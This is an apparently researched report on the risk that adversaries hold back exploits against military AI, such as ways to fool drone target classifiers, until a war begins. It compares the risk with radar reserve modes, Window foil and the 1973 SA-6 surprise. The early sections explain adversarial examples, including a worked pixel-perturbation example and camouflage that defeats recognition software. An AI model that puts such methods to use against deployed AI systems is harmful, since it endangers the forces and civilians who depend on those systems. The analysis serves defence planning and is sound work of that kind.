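# Exploits held in reserve and the risk of surprise AI failure when war begins

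## What it means to hold back an exploit against military AI

A withheld exploit is a way to defeat an opponent's equipment that the attacker could use now but keeps secret for a more important occasion. Armed forces have held back radar countermeasures in this way, and intelligence agencies have held back software flaws. Military artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new kind of exploit to withhold, because drones and intelligence systems increasingly depend on software that learns from examples how to recognize a tank or a ship. A rival that works out how to mislead that software has to decide whether to do it at once or wait for a war.

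Suppose a country buys forty thousand attack drones, all running the same recognition software. Its army tests them for three years, in snow and dust, under jamming and against its own decoys, and they pass. Two years before a war, engineers in a neighboring country recover a drone that crashed near the border. They test its software and find that it classifies a truck as background if heated panels are arranged a certain way on the roof. They tell almost nobody. The neighbor builds the panels but keeps them in storage, and never fits them in an exercise where a satellite might photograph them. On the first morning of the war, its crews bolt the panels on, and the drones fly over its supply columns without locking on to anything. The drones still work as well as they did in their last test, but that test didn't include the panels. Retraining the software may take the defenders only a couple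 of weeks, but the columns will have crossed the river by then.

The case is invented, but its technology is close to what armies now use. The explanation below starts with the older half of that technology.

### Radar, jamming and decoys

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and uses the delay before an echo returns to measure distance. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometers a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from an object 150 kilometers away. Jamming means transmitting on the frequency the enemy is using, so that the receiver cannot pick the echo, or a pilot's commands, out of the noise. A transmitter can also send a false signal that passes for a real one. These are all part of electronic warfare, the military use, jamming and deception of radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals. Decoys fool the same sensors with a real object. Russia's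 Gerbera drone is mostly foam, but it carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar energy so strongly that the drone's echo resembles that of an armed Shahed attack drone. Édouard Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, put the price of such drones below $10,000 in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

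### What military autonomy does today

Jamming is a major reason armies want autonomous systems, which can carry out tasks such as finding or attacking a target without a human directing each step. An ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot and is usually lost if the enemy jams that link. One remedy is to trail a fiber-optic cable behind the drone, and another is to let an onboard computer finish the flight.

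The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone that dozens of military units use, takes the second course. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv. The pilot steered toward a moving car, selected it, and let go of the control stick when a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. Its onboard computer can take over for the last 500 meters, using a neural network (a kind of learned software) that its makers trained on hours of combat footage. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

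Ground vehicles have been slower to follow because the terrain is harder to navigate. By December 2026, Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade had tested an AI navigation system on a ground robot in combat. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls this a world first.

Much military AI is used only in headquarters. Ukraine's Griselda system transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out names and places, and puts the results on a shared map. Its founder told CSIS that it removes 99 percent of the human labor. The American Maven Smart System is similarly ambitious but works mainly on images. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites an official who credited image recognition with raising the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The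 official credited the addition of Claude, a large language model, with raising it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

As late as August 2026, Steckler wrote that every unmanned system in the war in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds, so the imaginary army with its forty thousand drones relies more on recognition software than Ukraine does. But the trend toward autonomy is fairly clear. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre expects human oversight to weaken as the pace of war rises, because people will not be able to supervise everything the software does and will have to trust it.

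Autonomy also changes what is worth attacking. A jammer is enough to stop a drone that needs its pilot until the end of the flight. If the drone can finish the flight alone, the enemy has to shoot it down, hide from it, or mislead the software that picks out the target in the image.

### How a learned classifier reaches a decision, and how to mislead it

CSIS divides target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. The software scans the scene for anything of interest, assigns what it finds to a category such as "truck" or "person", and follows it from one image to the next. Most problems arise during classification.

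Engineers make software that recognizes trucks by training a neural network on thousands of labeled images, rather than by writing rules for what a truck looks like. The network is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the formula gives the right label for most of the images. The weights then stay fixed until someone retrains the network. The network uses the pixel values of a new image to calculate a score for each category, and the software reports the category with the highest score, often only if that score exceeds a threshold. The scores depend on whatever features separated the categories in the training images. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) lists shape, texture, markings and color patterns. If nearly every truck in the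 training images was dark green, dark green will count toward "truck", whether or not the engineers intended it.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning system misreads it. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a truck when the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a truck scores 1.5. An opponent who knows the weights can darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, which a person would barely notice. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, so the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier no longer reports a truck. Real networks are far more complicated, but small, well-chosen changes can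 add up in them in much the same way.

The attacker can start without stealing the weights. According to Breaking Defense (2019), an adversary who sees enough of a system's inputs and outputs can deduce what happens in between.

Nobody can adjust single pixels on a battlefield, so the methods there are cruder. In June 2026 Amos Chapple of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty described Russian military vehicles painted in vivid stripes, which he compared in *Zebra Trucks* to the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explained in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. This weakness is usually called brittleness, and UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision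 Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) traces it to the models' reliance on very specific features. As another example, Steckler recalls the U.S. Marines who got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

An analyst at the British defense institute RUSI said in its *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that how well the stripes work depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera, since a striped truck with a hot engine may still look like a truck in the infrared. Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the drones' makers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

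### Vulnerability, exploit, zero-day, withheld exploit

The rest of this report relies mainly on four terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an opponent could use against it. An exploit is a worked-out way to use a vulnerability, through code, a signal, an object or behavior. In the invented case, the vulnerability is the software's dependence on the heat pattern of a truck's roof, and the exploit is the set of panels and the knowledge of how to arrange them. A zero-day is a software vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. A withheld exploit is one its owner could use today but chooses to save.

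A failure caused by a held-back exploit is easy to confuse with other failures of a military system, but the differences affect what a defender can do.

In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which Scharre blames on automation that the operators did not properly understand. These were accidents, so no enemy chose when they happened. An enemy would be glad to reproduce what followed, though. After the second shootdown, Scharre writes, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

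An undiscovered flaw may surface in a test, in combat, or never. It becomes an exploit only when somebody finds it and works out how to use it, and only then can anybody choose when it does harm.

Some weaknesses are known but have not been fixed. Skydio, an American manufacturer, sent Ukraine drones that operated on static radio frequencies, in line with U.S. military requirements from the early 2010s. The company had warned that the drones would be vulnerable to jamming, and Russian jamming crippled them. A commander who knows of such a weakness can at least plan around it. Machine learning as a whole is in a somewhat similar position. Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called such systems "rife with vulnerabilities" in a public guide for policymakers. But a defender can know that classifiers can be fooled without knowing which arrangement of panels will fool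 a particular one. A withheld exploit relies on that missing detail, without which the defender may have nothing specific to repair.

There is no publicly known case of a state using a withheld exploit against an enemy's military AI. The striped trucks are the closest example, but their paint was not held in reserve. Russian forces applied it in the middle of a war, in response to drones that were already hitting their supply lines, and photographs soon circulated on social media. Russian crews had earlier improvised in a similar way by covering parked aircraft with tires, which TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* explains as an attempt to confuse missile seekers that compare what they detect with stored images. Maurin, who would benefit commercially if deception worked on automated classifiers, calls that effect "my proposal, not an observed result."

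The lack of a public case is weaker evidence here than it would be elsewhere, because a state holding such an exploit would hide it. There is at least public evidence of intent. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that treats an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power as targets. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, decoy guns and false unit signatures drew fire from a force with AI-assisted targeting. The force gave away its positions by firing and lost more than half of its firing units. The exercise shows an army practicing the deception of AI in general, but not that it holds a particular exploit for a particular enemy.

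### The argument in four premises

The fear behind the invented case depends on four claims.

1. States that find a weakness in an enemy's military AI will sometimes keep it for the opening of a war, even when they could profit from it sooner.
2. Exploits against learned systems survive storage. One that works today has a fair chance of still working in a year or two, after the enemy has updated its software.
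3. Peacetime testing cannot rule such weaknesses out, however thorough it is.
4. One exploit can disable every system that shares the weakness, at about the same time.

If all four hold, a good test record and years of reliable service are weak evidence of how the AI will perform on the first day of a war, because the enemy has deliberately held back the exploit. The enemy would choose when the failure happened, and it would affect the whole force with as little time as possible for repair. Planners would then have reason to keep weapons that do not depend on the same software, and to rely on them most in the first battles. Crises would also become more dangerous, because a government whose exploit might stop working after the next software update has a motive to fight before the update, and a government that suspects its own drones are vulnerable has no sure way to check them.

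The argument depends on all four claims. If states use their exploits as soon as they have them, the flaws come to light in small engagements and engineers fix them. If exploits go stale within weeks, those held in reserve won't work when war comes. If testing could find the flaws, the defender could remove them beforehand, and if drones failed only a few at a time, an army could absorb the loss like any other. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of all four at about 24 percent. The claims are probably not independent, and each is a matter of degree. An exploit that disables a third of a force for three days is less severe than the one in the story, but an attacker might still plan an opening offensive around it.

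## Wartime reserve modes and other capabilities hidden in peacetime

Armed forces were hiding some capabilities of their radar and radio equipment long before they had AI systems that an enemy could attack. They routinely keep wartime reserve modes, which are settings or procedures left unused in peacetime so that an enemy cannot study them. The US military's definition covers sensors, communications, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. To qualify, a mode must help in battle if enemy commanders do not know about it or misunderstand it, and it must be something they could exploit or neutralize if they learned of it in advance. An earlier version of the definition added that forces deliberately hold such modes back and use them "seldom, if ever" before a war or emergency.

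The second condition rules out most military secrets, such as a faster engine, which is still faster after the enemy has read about it. A radar frequency can meet the condition, because it loses much of its value once somebody has prepared to jam it.

### What a force can hold in reserve

Radar operators can change a radar's frequency, the length and timing of its pulses (its waveform), and the pattern in which its beam sweeps the sky. A radar might use ten channels in exercises and save five more for war, or sweep in steady circles in peacetime and irregularly once war begins. Two radios can switch frequencies together in a prearranged sequence, and an army can keep some sequences unused until war. It can also hold back jamming techniques and procedures, such as rules for when a battery switches on its radar.

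Smith and Tourangeau (2021), in *Electronic Protective Measures*, list several features that help a radar escape detection and jamming, including frequency agility, control of transmitting power and advanced scan patterns. A force can train with some settings of these features and save the rest for war. Smith and Tourangeau also describe radios that use software to set their frequency and bandwidth and that technicians can reprogram remotely. A reserve mode for such a radio could be a file kept in a safe until war begins, instead of being stored in the radio.

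### How recorded signals become countermeasures

Anyone with a suitable receiver in range can record a radar's signals. Aircraft, ships and ground stations do this in peacetime, often from just outside another country's territory. Analysts measure each signal's frequency, pulse rate and scan pattern to identify the type of radar. Engineers can then build a receiver that warns pilots of that radar and a jammer tuned to it.

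The radar warning receivers on the Vulcan, a British nuclear bomber of the Cold War, show how closely such equipment depends on the signals its designers expect. Wing Commander Rod Powell, who operated the Vulcan's electronics, described the first receiver in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). It covered frequencies from roughly 2.5 to 12 gigahertz and lit an orange lamp when a signal crossed a preset threshold of pulse rate or pulse width. The operator then judged the threat partly by the pitch of the pulses in his headphones. If a Soviet missile battery had switched to 15 gigahertz on the first day of a war, the lamp would not have lit. In the early 1970s the Vulcans received a new set that reached 18 gigahertz, which covered newer radars in the higher band.

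The Second World War is a fuller example of what patient collection can reveal. In February 1942 British raiders captured most of a German Würzburg radar at Bruneval, on the French coast. According to the Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of its official history of the Canadian air force, intelligence officers combined this with photographs of radar sites and recordings of how the defenses responded when British aircraft probed them. By May they knew that each German ground controller could handle only one interception at a time, which helped persuade Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, to send his aircraft in dense concentrations. The Germans were also listening to the British, whose crews had to test their electronic equipment before a raid. They could often tell from those tests and from warnings to Allied shipping, by mid-afternoon, which squadrons were coming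 and by what route.

An unused mode escapes all this because there is no signal to record. Analysts may still guess from the size of an antenna which frequencies it could handle, and a spy may steal the manual. Once the mode is in use, the enemy can start recording its signal.

### Keeping the secret, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to lock the switch for the mode in peacetime, or to leave the mode out of the peacetime software. Engineers can test the equipment in an indoor chamber lined with material that absorbs radio waves, or on a remote range when no foreign ship or satellite is in position to listen. Commanders can also limit how many people know about the mode. These precautions all make it harder to find out whether the mode works.

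The Royal Air Force (RAF) ran into this problem when it calibrated the Vulcan's jammers. About every 90 days, each aircraft was supposed to fly toward a ground station at Stornoway, in the Scottish islands, switching its jammers on and off at set distances while the station measured their output. The Soviet Union kept a ship nearby to measure the same signals, so the range was often out of action. Powell suspected that the Soviets still knew as much about the jammers as the RAF did.

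Crews may also go to war without understanding their own equipment. One of the Vulcan bomber's main jammers sent its noise downward in a cone, at about 45 degrees on every side. From 50,000 feet, the cone covered a circle some 30 kilometers across. In 1963 the bombers switched to low-level attack, and from 250 feet the circle was only about 150 meters across, which made the jammer almost useless. Nobody changed the antennas or the instructions, which told crews to switch everything on when they crossed a line on the map. Crews began to understand the problem only in the 1970s, after the RAF opened a range at Spadeadam, in northern England, where they could use their jammers against replicas of Soviet radars. Powell blames training and habit for this more than secrecy. But it took realistic practice to expose the fault, and crews get little or none with a mode they aren't allowed to switch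 on in peacetime.

Reserve modes could also disrupt allied forces. Smith and Tourangeau describe an American jammer that blocked the radio signals used to set off roadside bombs, but also blocked the radios of the convoy it was protecting. Soldiers had to choose between jamming the bombs and calling for help, and some died as a result. This happened even though the jammer was in regular use. A reserve mode that no ally has encountered could cause similar interference across a coalition on the first day of a war, or an ally's warning receiver could misidentify it as an enemy radar.

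### Hiding one's own settings or the enemy's weakness

The US military classes wartime reserve modes as a form of protection, which fits examples such as a spare frequency that protects its owner's radar. The definition also covers countermeasures such as jamming techniques, which take advantage of weaknesses in someone else's equipment, so a force that saves a jamming technique for war is withholding an exploit.

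A spare radar frequency is easier to keep in working order than an exploit. An air force can test the frequency on its own radar, in secret, as often as it likes. An exploit depends on equipment that the enemy controls. The enemy may change that equipment at any time, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and the exploit's owner may never find out. Testing the exploit on the real target risks revealing it. If the owner's forces use similar equipment, they may have the same weakness, and using the exploit would then show the enemy how to attack them in the same way.

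A way to fool an enemy drone's recognition software has all the drawbacks of an exploit. Window, the British code name for strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, is therefore a much better guide than spare frequencies to how states would handle such a method.

### Why Britain and Germany both held back Window

A conducting strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects the radar's signal strongly. The Würzburg sets that aimed German anti-aircraft guns worked at a wavelength of 53.6 centimeters, so the right length was about 27 centimeters. A falling bundle of such strips looked much like an aircraft on the radar screen, and with enough bundles in the air the operator could not pick out the bombers.

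The British Chiefs of Staff approved the use of Window, foil that confused radar, in April 1942. Then Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would affect the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. German bombers could therefore use it against British night fighters, so the Chiefs withdrew their permission. By then Window was common gossip in the RAF, and it soon inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumor that the trials had failed. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle.

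*Düppel considerations*, an online history named after the German word for radar-jamming foil, summarizes a wartime German timetable of the subject. It lists a conference on countering foil in January 1942, and one entry is dated August 1941, though that may be a typing error. In October 1942 the German air ministry called for immediate countermeasures. Germany had also considered dropping foil itself, but according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, it held back for fear of giving the British a tool against German radar.

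The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* attributes the restraint to uncertainty, because neither side was sure that the other knew the technique. That may explain the early months, but Britain waited another nine months after its intelligence had settled the question. Sir Sholto Douglas, who commanded the home fighter force, still feared what foil would do to his night fighters. Possibly the Germans knew the technique and would not use it unless the British did. Even Bomber Command, which stood to gain most, did not argue strongly for using foil at a decisive meeting in November 1942. Harris later wrote that he had been certain in 1942 that it was time to use it, but his biographer Henry Probert told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that he had found no sign of Harris firmly supporting Window before April 1943.

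The balance of bomber forces had changed. Between April 1 and July 14, 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany, by British estimates, lost 27. The Chiefs of Staff calculated that Window would have saved 286 of the British aircraft and their crews, equal to a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. That is exactly a third of the losses and probably too high. A staff paper that had arrived at a similar share assumed that, under Window, German radar-guided fighters and guns would hit nothing. A flat third also makes no allowance for the Germans adapting. Even so, Britain plainly lost many bombers and crews by waiting.

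Despite the delay, Window was still not ready when planners met in April 1943 to bring it into service. They learned that the foil in production was the wrong size and that there was too little of it. An automatic dispenser was eighteen months away, so a member of each crew would have to drop the bundles by hand. The Chiefs then postponed Window again, until after the invasion of Sicily. On July 15 Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defense, was still worried about German retaliation, but Churchill took personal responsibility for going ahead.

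Window only partly supports the first premise, that states save exploits for the opening of a war. It shows that a government can hold back an effective exploit for more than a year while its own aircrews die for lack of it. But this happened in the middle of a war, and Britain waited mainly because it feared retaliation, not to pick the most damaging moment. That fear might be weaker with AI, because British and German radars had the same weakness, whereas an arrangement of panels that fools one army's classifier may not affect another's.

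### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of July 24, 1943, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg. Each crew dropped a bundle of foil every minute on the way in and out. British listeners heard confused German controllers and pilots on the radio, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. Twelve bombers did not return, compared with about 48 had losses matched the average rate of the previous six heavy raids on the city. The bombing killed some 1,500 people that night, and the raids that followed devastated Hamburg.

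| Raid | Share of bombers missing |
|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window | 6.1% |
| Hamburg, July 24, 1943 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, July 27 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, July 29 | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, August 2 | 4.0% |
| Berlin, August 31 | 7.6% |
| Berlin, September 3 | 6.3% |

German adaptation caused only part of the rise. Thunderstorms made the August 2 raid unusually dangerous. The flight to Berlin was also much longer. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* notes that 17 of the 47 bombers lost there on August 31 were Stirlings, a type that was no longer useful on such long raids.

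Still, the Germans adapted quickly. By the second Hamburg raid, three nights after the first, controllers had stopped trying to steer each fighter to a particular bomber. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream and left pilots to find their own targets. Other pilots waited over the city under attack and, without using radar, looked for bombers lit up by the fires below. The Germans had begun trying this tactic, called Wild Boar, before Window appeared, according to the Government of Canada's history. One radar operator recalled seeing about twenty bombers over Berlin in a short time, and said radar had nothing to do with his crew's success. On August 31, German aircraft also dropped flares from above to light up the bombers. Bomber crews who strayed from the cloud of foil suffered most.

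Fixing the radar itself took longer. On August 10, German engineers demonstrated a device that used the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it moves. Foil drifts slowly on the wind, so its echo differs from a bomber's. On September 11 they showed an improved version, along with a second device that recognized the flicker spinning propellers add to an echo. Equipping the whole defense with these devices would take longer still.

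German specialists had been discussing the threat for at least eighteen months before the first raid, and a test center had proposed the Doppler method in January 1943. The defense still collapsed on the first night. The Germans knew the exact trick, which the defenders of a drone force probably would not, but this knowledge helped them little because they had no remedy in service. They recovered quickly because their pilots could fall back on eyesight, which foil did not affect.

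Window remained useful after it stopped being a surprise. From the first Hamburg raid to mid-November 1943, Bomber Command lost 4.1 percent of the aircraft it sent on major raids against Germany, compared with 4.7 percent in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr, even though many of the later targets were farther away. The Germans never used foil very effectively against Britain, though British leaders had long worried about such retaliation.

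## Technological surprise in the Arab–Israeli wars of 1973 and 1982

A force suffers a technological surprise when it is harmed because it did not know, or did not act on, what an enemy's equipment could do. It may not know that a weapon exists, or it may know of the weapon but lack the details needed to counter it, such as a radar's frequency. It may also know enough but fail to prepare, as happened with the German radar crews around Hamburg, even though German engineers understood Window well.

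Complete ignorance also hurt the Germans in that war, because they did not know that Britain was reading their Enigma messages with the help of an early computing device, the Bombe. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report on US Army research, classifies surprises by origin, such as a secret advance (the Bombe is an example), a scientific breakthrough or a new use for old equipment. For a defender, it is more useful to classify them by what the victim knew, because the remedy depends on it. An army finds out about an unknown weapon through spies, luck or its own research. If it knows of the weapon but lacks details, it can get them by recording the enemy's signals. If it has the details and still does nothing, more intelligence won't help.

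Kim's *Modern Technology and Military Technological Surprise* describes an intermediate case in which planners dimly notice a threat but neglect it because they are busy preparing for another. The army with forty thousand drones in the invented case lacked only the details of the threat.

Israel suffered technological surprise in 1973 and inflicted it in 1982, and Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles were central to both episodes. In the war of June 1967, the Israeli air force had destroyed most of the Egyptian and Syrian air forces on the ground in a few hours. Egypt and Syria concluded that their armies could not win anything unless they stopped Israeli aircraft. They spent the next six years building air defenses of guns and surface-to-air missiles, with Soviet equipment and advice. On the afternoon of October 6, 1973, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal into the Sinai desert, and Syria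 attacked on the Golan Heights.

### The SA-6 and the guns beneath it

Israeli pilots had already faced the older Soviet missiles, the SA-2 and SA-3, in the War of Attrition, a border conflict with Egypt that ended in August 1970. A ground radar tracked the aircraft with pulses, and a transmitter steered the missile toward it by radio command. Israel had developed jammers against these defenses. By 1973 the SA-2 posed little threat, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975, released in 2012).

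The SA-6's crew instead held a continuous radar beam on the aircraft, and the missile homed on the reflection. A jammer that confuses a pulsed radar or drowns out steering commands does little against this method. Nor does a warning receiver that recognizes radars by their pulses, like the one in the Vulcan bomber, because a continuous beam has no pulses. Israel had no jammer for the SA-6. Even with one, its pilots would have been vulnerable, because the missiles and guns used so many radio bands that no fighter could carry jammers for all of them.

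The SA-6 was also mobile. Each tracked launcher carried three missiles, and crews could move it between attacks. Egypt and Syria had received 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973.

An aircraft can often escape a radar-guided missile by flying very low, where hills hide it and ground echoes mask it on radar. Egypt and Syria covered the low altitudes with the ZSU-23-4, a tracked vehicle with four radar-aimed 23-millimeter cannon, and the SA-7, a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile. Israeli pilots tried approaching high and then diving almost vertically on the launchers of the radar-guided SA-6, which climbed at a shallow angle just after launch. This worked against the SA-6, but Meyer explains in *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 2)* that the dive brought the aircraft within range of the ZSU-23-4 before the pilot could pull out.

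Pilots were safer above 10,000 feet, where the guns could not reach them effectively and they had enough warning of an SA-6 launch to dodge the missile. But they bombed much less accurately from that height, especially while dodging. They also gave up napalm and strafing almost entirely, because both need a long, low approach. Egyptian troops packed into their bridgeheads east of the canal in the first day or so would have been ideal targets for either.

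### How many aircraft Israel lost

Most sources put Israel's losses at about 105 aircraft in nineteen days. Army Aviation's *Arab Ace in the Recent 20-Day War* attributes that number, plus two helicopters, to Washington. The CIA's total of 109 includes accidents and losses of unknown cause. Its analysts attributed 81 losses to ground fire: 40 to the larger missiles, 31 to guns, 4 to the SA-7 and 6 to some combination. Guns, which were already well known, brought down almost as many aircraft as the larger missiles. Bolia's *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* gives a higher figure of 100 losses to ground fire, with 4 more in air combat.

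Egyptian defenses shot down 14 Israeli aircraft in the first two days and a total of 32 by the end of the fourth. Most of those aircraft were trying to destroy the bridges over the canal, where Egypt had expected them and massed its defenses. On October 10 the air force stopped attacking the bridges, and its losses per sortie (one flight by one aircraft) over Egypt fell by more than four-fifths.

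| War, front and period | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Lost per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967, all fronts | 46 | about 3,300 | 1.4 |
| 1973, Egypt, October 6–9 | 32 | 1,897 | 1.7 |
| 1973, Egypt, October 10–24 | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.3 |
| 1973, Syria, whole war | 51 | about 2,800 | 1.8 |
| 1973, both fronts, whole war | 102 | about 11,200 | 0.9 |

Israel's loss rate was higher than average on some days, reaching 2.9 aircraft per 100 sorties over Egypt on October 7. On October 18, Israel lost six aircraft in 263 attack sorties there, and the next day it lost none in 357. It had lost 43 aircraft over Syria by October 13. The fighting on the Golan was close to Israeli towns, so the air force could not stay away from the missiles there as it could along the canal. The sortie totals for each front are partly estimates, because the CIA did not know where Israel had flown its defensive patrols.

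Other accounts make the first days of the war look worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) reports 50 aircraft lost in about 1,220 sorties in the first three days, a rate of 4 percent. The losses are compatible with the CIA's figures, but the sortie count is not, since the CIA counted 1,897 over Egypt alone in four days. Perhaps the smaller count leaves out patrols, which were much safer than attacks on ground targets. Army Aviation repeats a story, which the magazine traces to a Dutch UN observer, that SA-6 missiles shot down 30 aircraft over Syria in a single day. That is hard to believe if Israel lost 43 there in eight days to all causes.

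Despite all this, Israel lost fewer aircraft per sortie in 1973 than in 1967, when Arab air defenses were rudimentary. Over the whole of each war, the rate fell from about 1.4 aircraft per 100 sorties to 0.9. Meyer's *Missiles and Aircraft* gives a larger drop, from four to one, but four is close to the CIA's figure for the first day of the 1967 war, the worst of that war. The CIA's analysts called the Egyptian system's record of shooting down aircraft "dismal", considering its size and the advance warning its crews had.

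Israel's air force was still in greater danger in 1973 than in 1967, even though it lost fewer aircraft per sortie. It flew more than three times as many sorties and lost nearly a third of the 354 aircraft it had at the start, compared with about a fifth of its fleet in 1967. The missiles were meant to protect Arab troops, and they did so fairly well. Israeli pilots could no longer circle over the battlefield looking for targets, and Egyptian convoys jammed together at the canal crossings often went unharmed.

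### What Israel knew before the war

Concealment explains only part of this. Israeli pilots had fought Egyptian missiles three years earlier, and the air force knew Egypt and Syria had acquired many more since. A chapter in the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* describes Israeli plans to destroy the missile sites in a series of attacks timed to the second. The planners assumed the air force would have time to do this at the start of a war, before it had to help the army. Bolia adds that they counted on at least 48 hours' notice, which military intelligence had guaranteed.

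Israel did not get the notice it needed. Egypt had sent misleading radio messages, including permission for officers to go on pilgrimage to Mecca, and Israeli analysts took them at face value. They also ignored an intercepted order for Egyptian troops to break the Ramadan fast. By the time the Israeli government believed that war was coming, it had decided for political reasons not to strike first. The air force then had to attack the bridges and the Syrian tanks while nearly all the missile batteries were still working. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) lists 1973 as a surprise attack, a category it separates from surprises caused by a new weapon. But the surprise attack made the missiles far more effective, because it ruined Israel's plan for dealing with them.

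But Israel also lacked details about the SA-6. The missile had never been used in combat before October 1973, so nobody had seen how it performed against real aircraft trying to evade it. Egypt kept its SA-6 units around airfields some 45 nautical miles west of the canal, then moved them to within five miles of it before the attack. Israel's jammers, which worked well against the missiles Israel had already faced, did nothing against the SA-6.

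Planning was probably the larger failure, but how much larger depends on whether the plan would have worked, and the evidence on that is mixed. Over Syria, Israeli aircraft hit one surface-to-air missile (SAM) site for every 70 attack sorties. The CIA concluded that they never broke down the defenses, but Meyer writes that they eventually destroyed most of them. If the CIA was right, 48 hours' warning might not have been enough without a jammer for the SA-6. David Ivry, the air force's deputy commander in 1973, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the surprise had left no time to eliminate the defenses. But he also said that the F-4 Phantom, Israel's main attack aircraft, had been "not successful against SAM batteries."

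### How the air force recovered

The quickest remedy was to avoid the missiles. Within four days the Israeli air force had stopped attacking the bridges, and it did much of its remaining work at the edges of the defended zone or from high altitude. Observers in helicopters watched for launches and warned the pilots. These changes saved aircraft but left the Egyptian army largely free from air attack.

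Israel regained its freedom in the air mainly with tanks and infantry. On the night of October 15, troops under General Ariel Sharon crossed the canal where Egyptian defenses were thin. Over the following days, they and the divisions that followed overran or shelled missile sites on the far bank. Israeli aircraft flew through the gap, and their activity peaked between October 18 and 22. The Egyptians had made this easier on October 14 by advancing beyond the protection of their own missiles, reportedly losing 200 tanks and 28 aircraft. An Egyptian division commander later said his troops took "unacceptable losses" from the air whenever they left the missile umbrella.

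The technical fix came last, with American weapons that arrived in the final week, including the Shrike missile, which homes on radar transmissions, and glide bombs that let pilots attack from farther away. According to Israel Defense's *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, Israeli engineers and the air force had "cracked" the SA-6's electronic guidance by the end of the war. But attacking the missile sites was still very dangerous. In The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, Eliahu Yitzhaki, who later ran the air force's electronic warfare, recalled telling his commander that a raid on October 17 was a suicide mission. Near the end of the war, Israel lost five Phantoms in one raid.

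The air force was also lucky in its opponents' equipment. SA-6 batteries normally worked with a separate long-range search radar, which NATO called Long Track, but Meyer notes that Egypt and Syria had never received it. Some of the tactics that got Israeli pilots past the SA-6 might have failed against a Soviet army that had the radar.

### Anti-tank missiles in the Sinai

The Israeli army was also surprised on the first afternoon. Egyptian infantry crossed the canal in small boats and brought two anti-tank weapons, the RPG-7, a short-range rocket launcher, and the Sagger, a missile that its operator steers through a wire unreeling behind it. Israeli tanks attacked them without infantry, as they had done successfully in 1967. About half of the 293 tanks Israel had in the Sinai when the war began were out of action within 36 hours. On October 8 an Israeli battalion charged into an ambush and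 lost nearly all its tanks.

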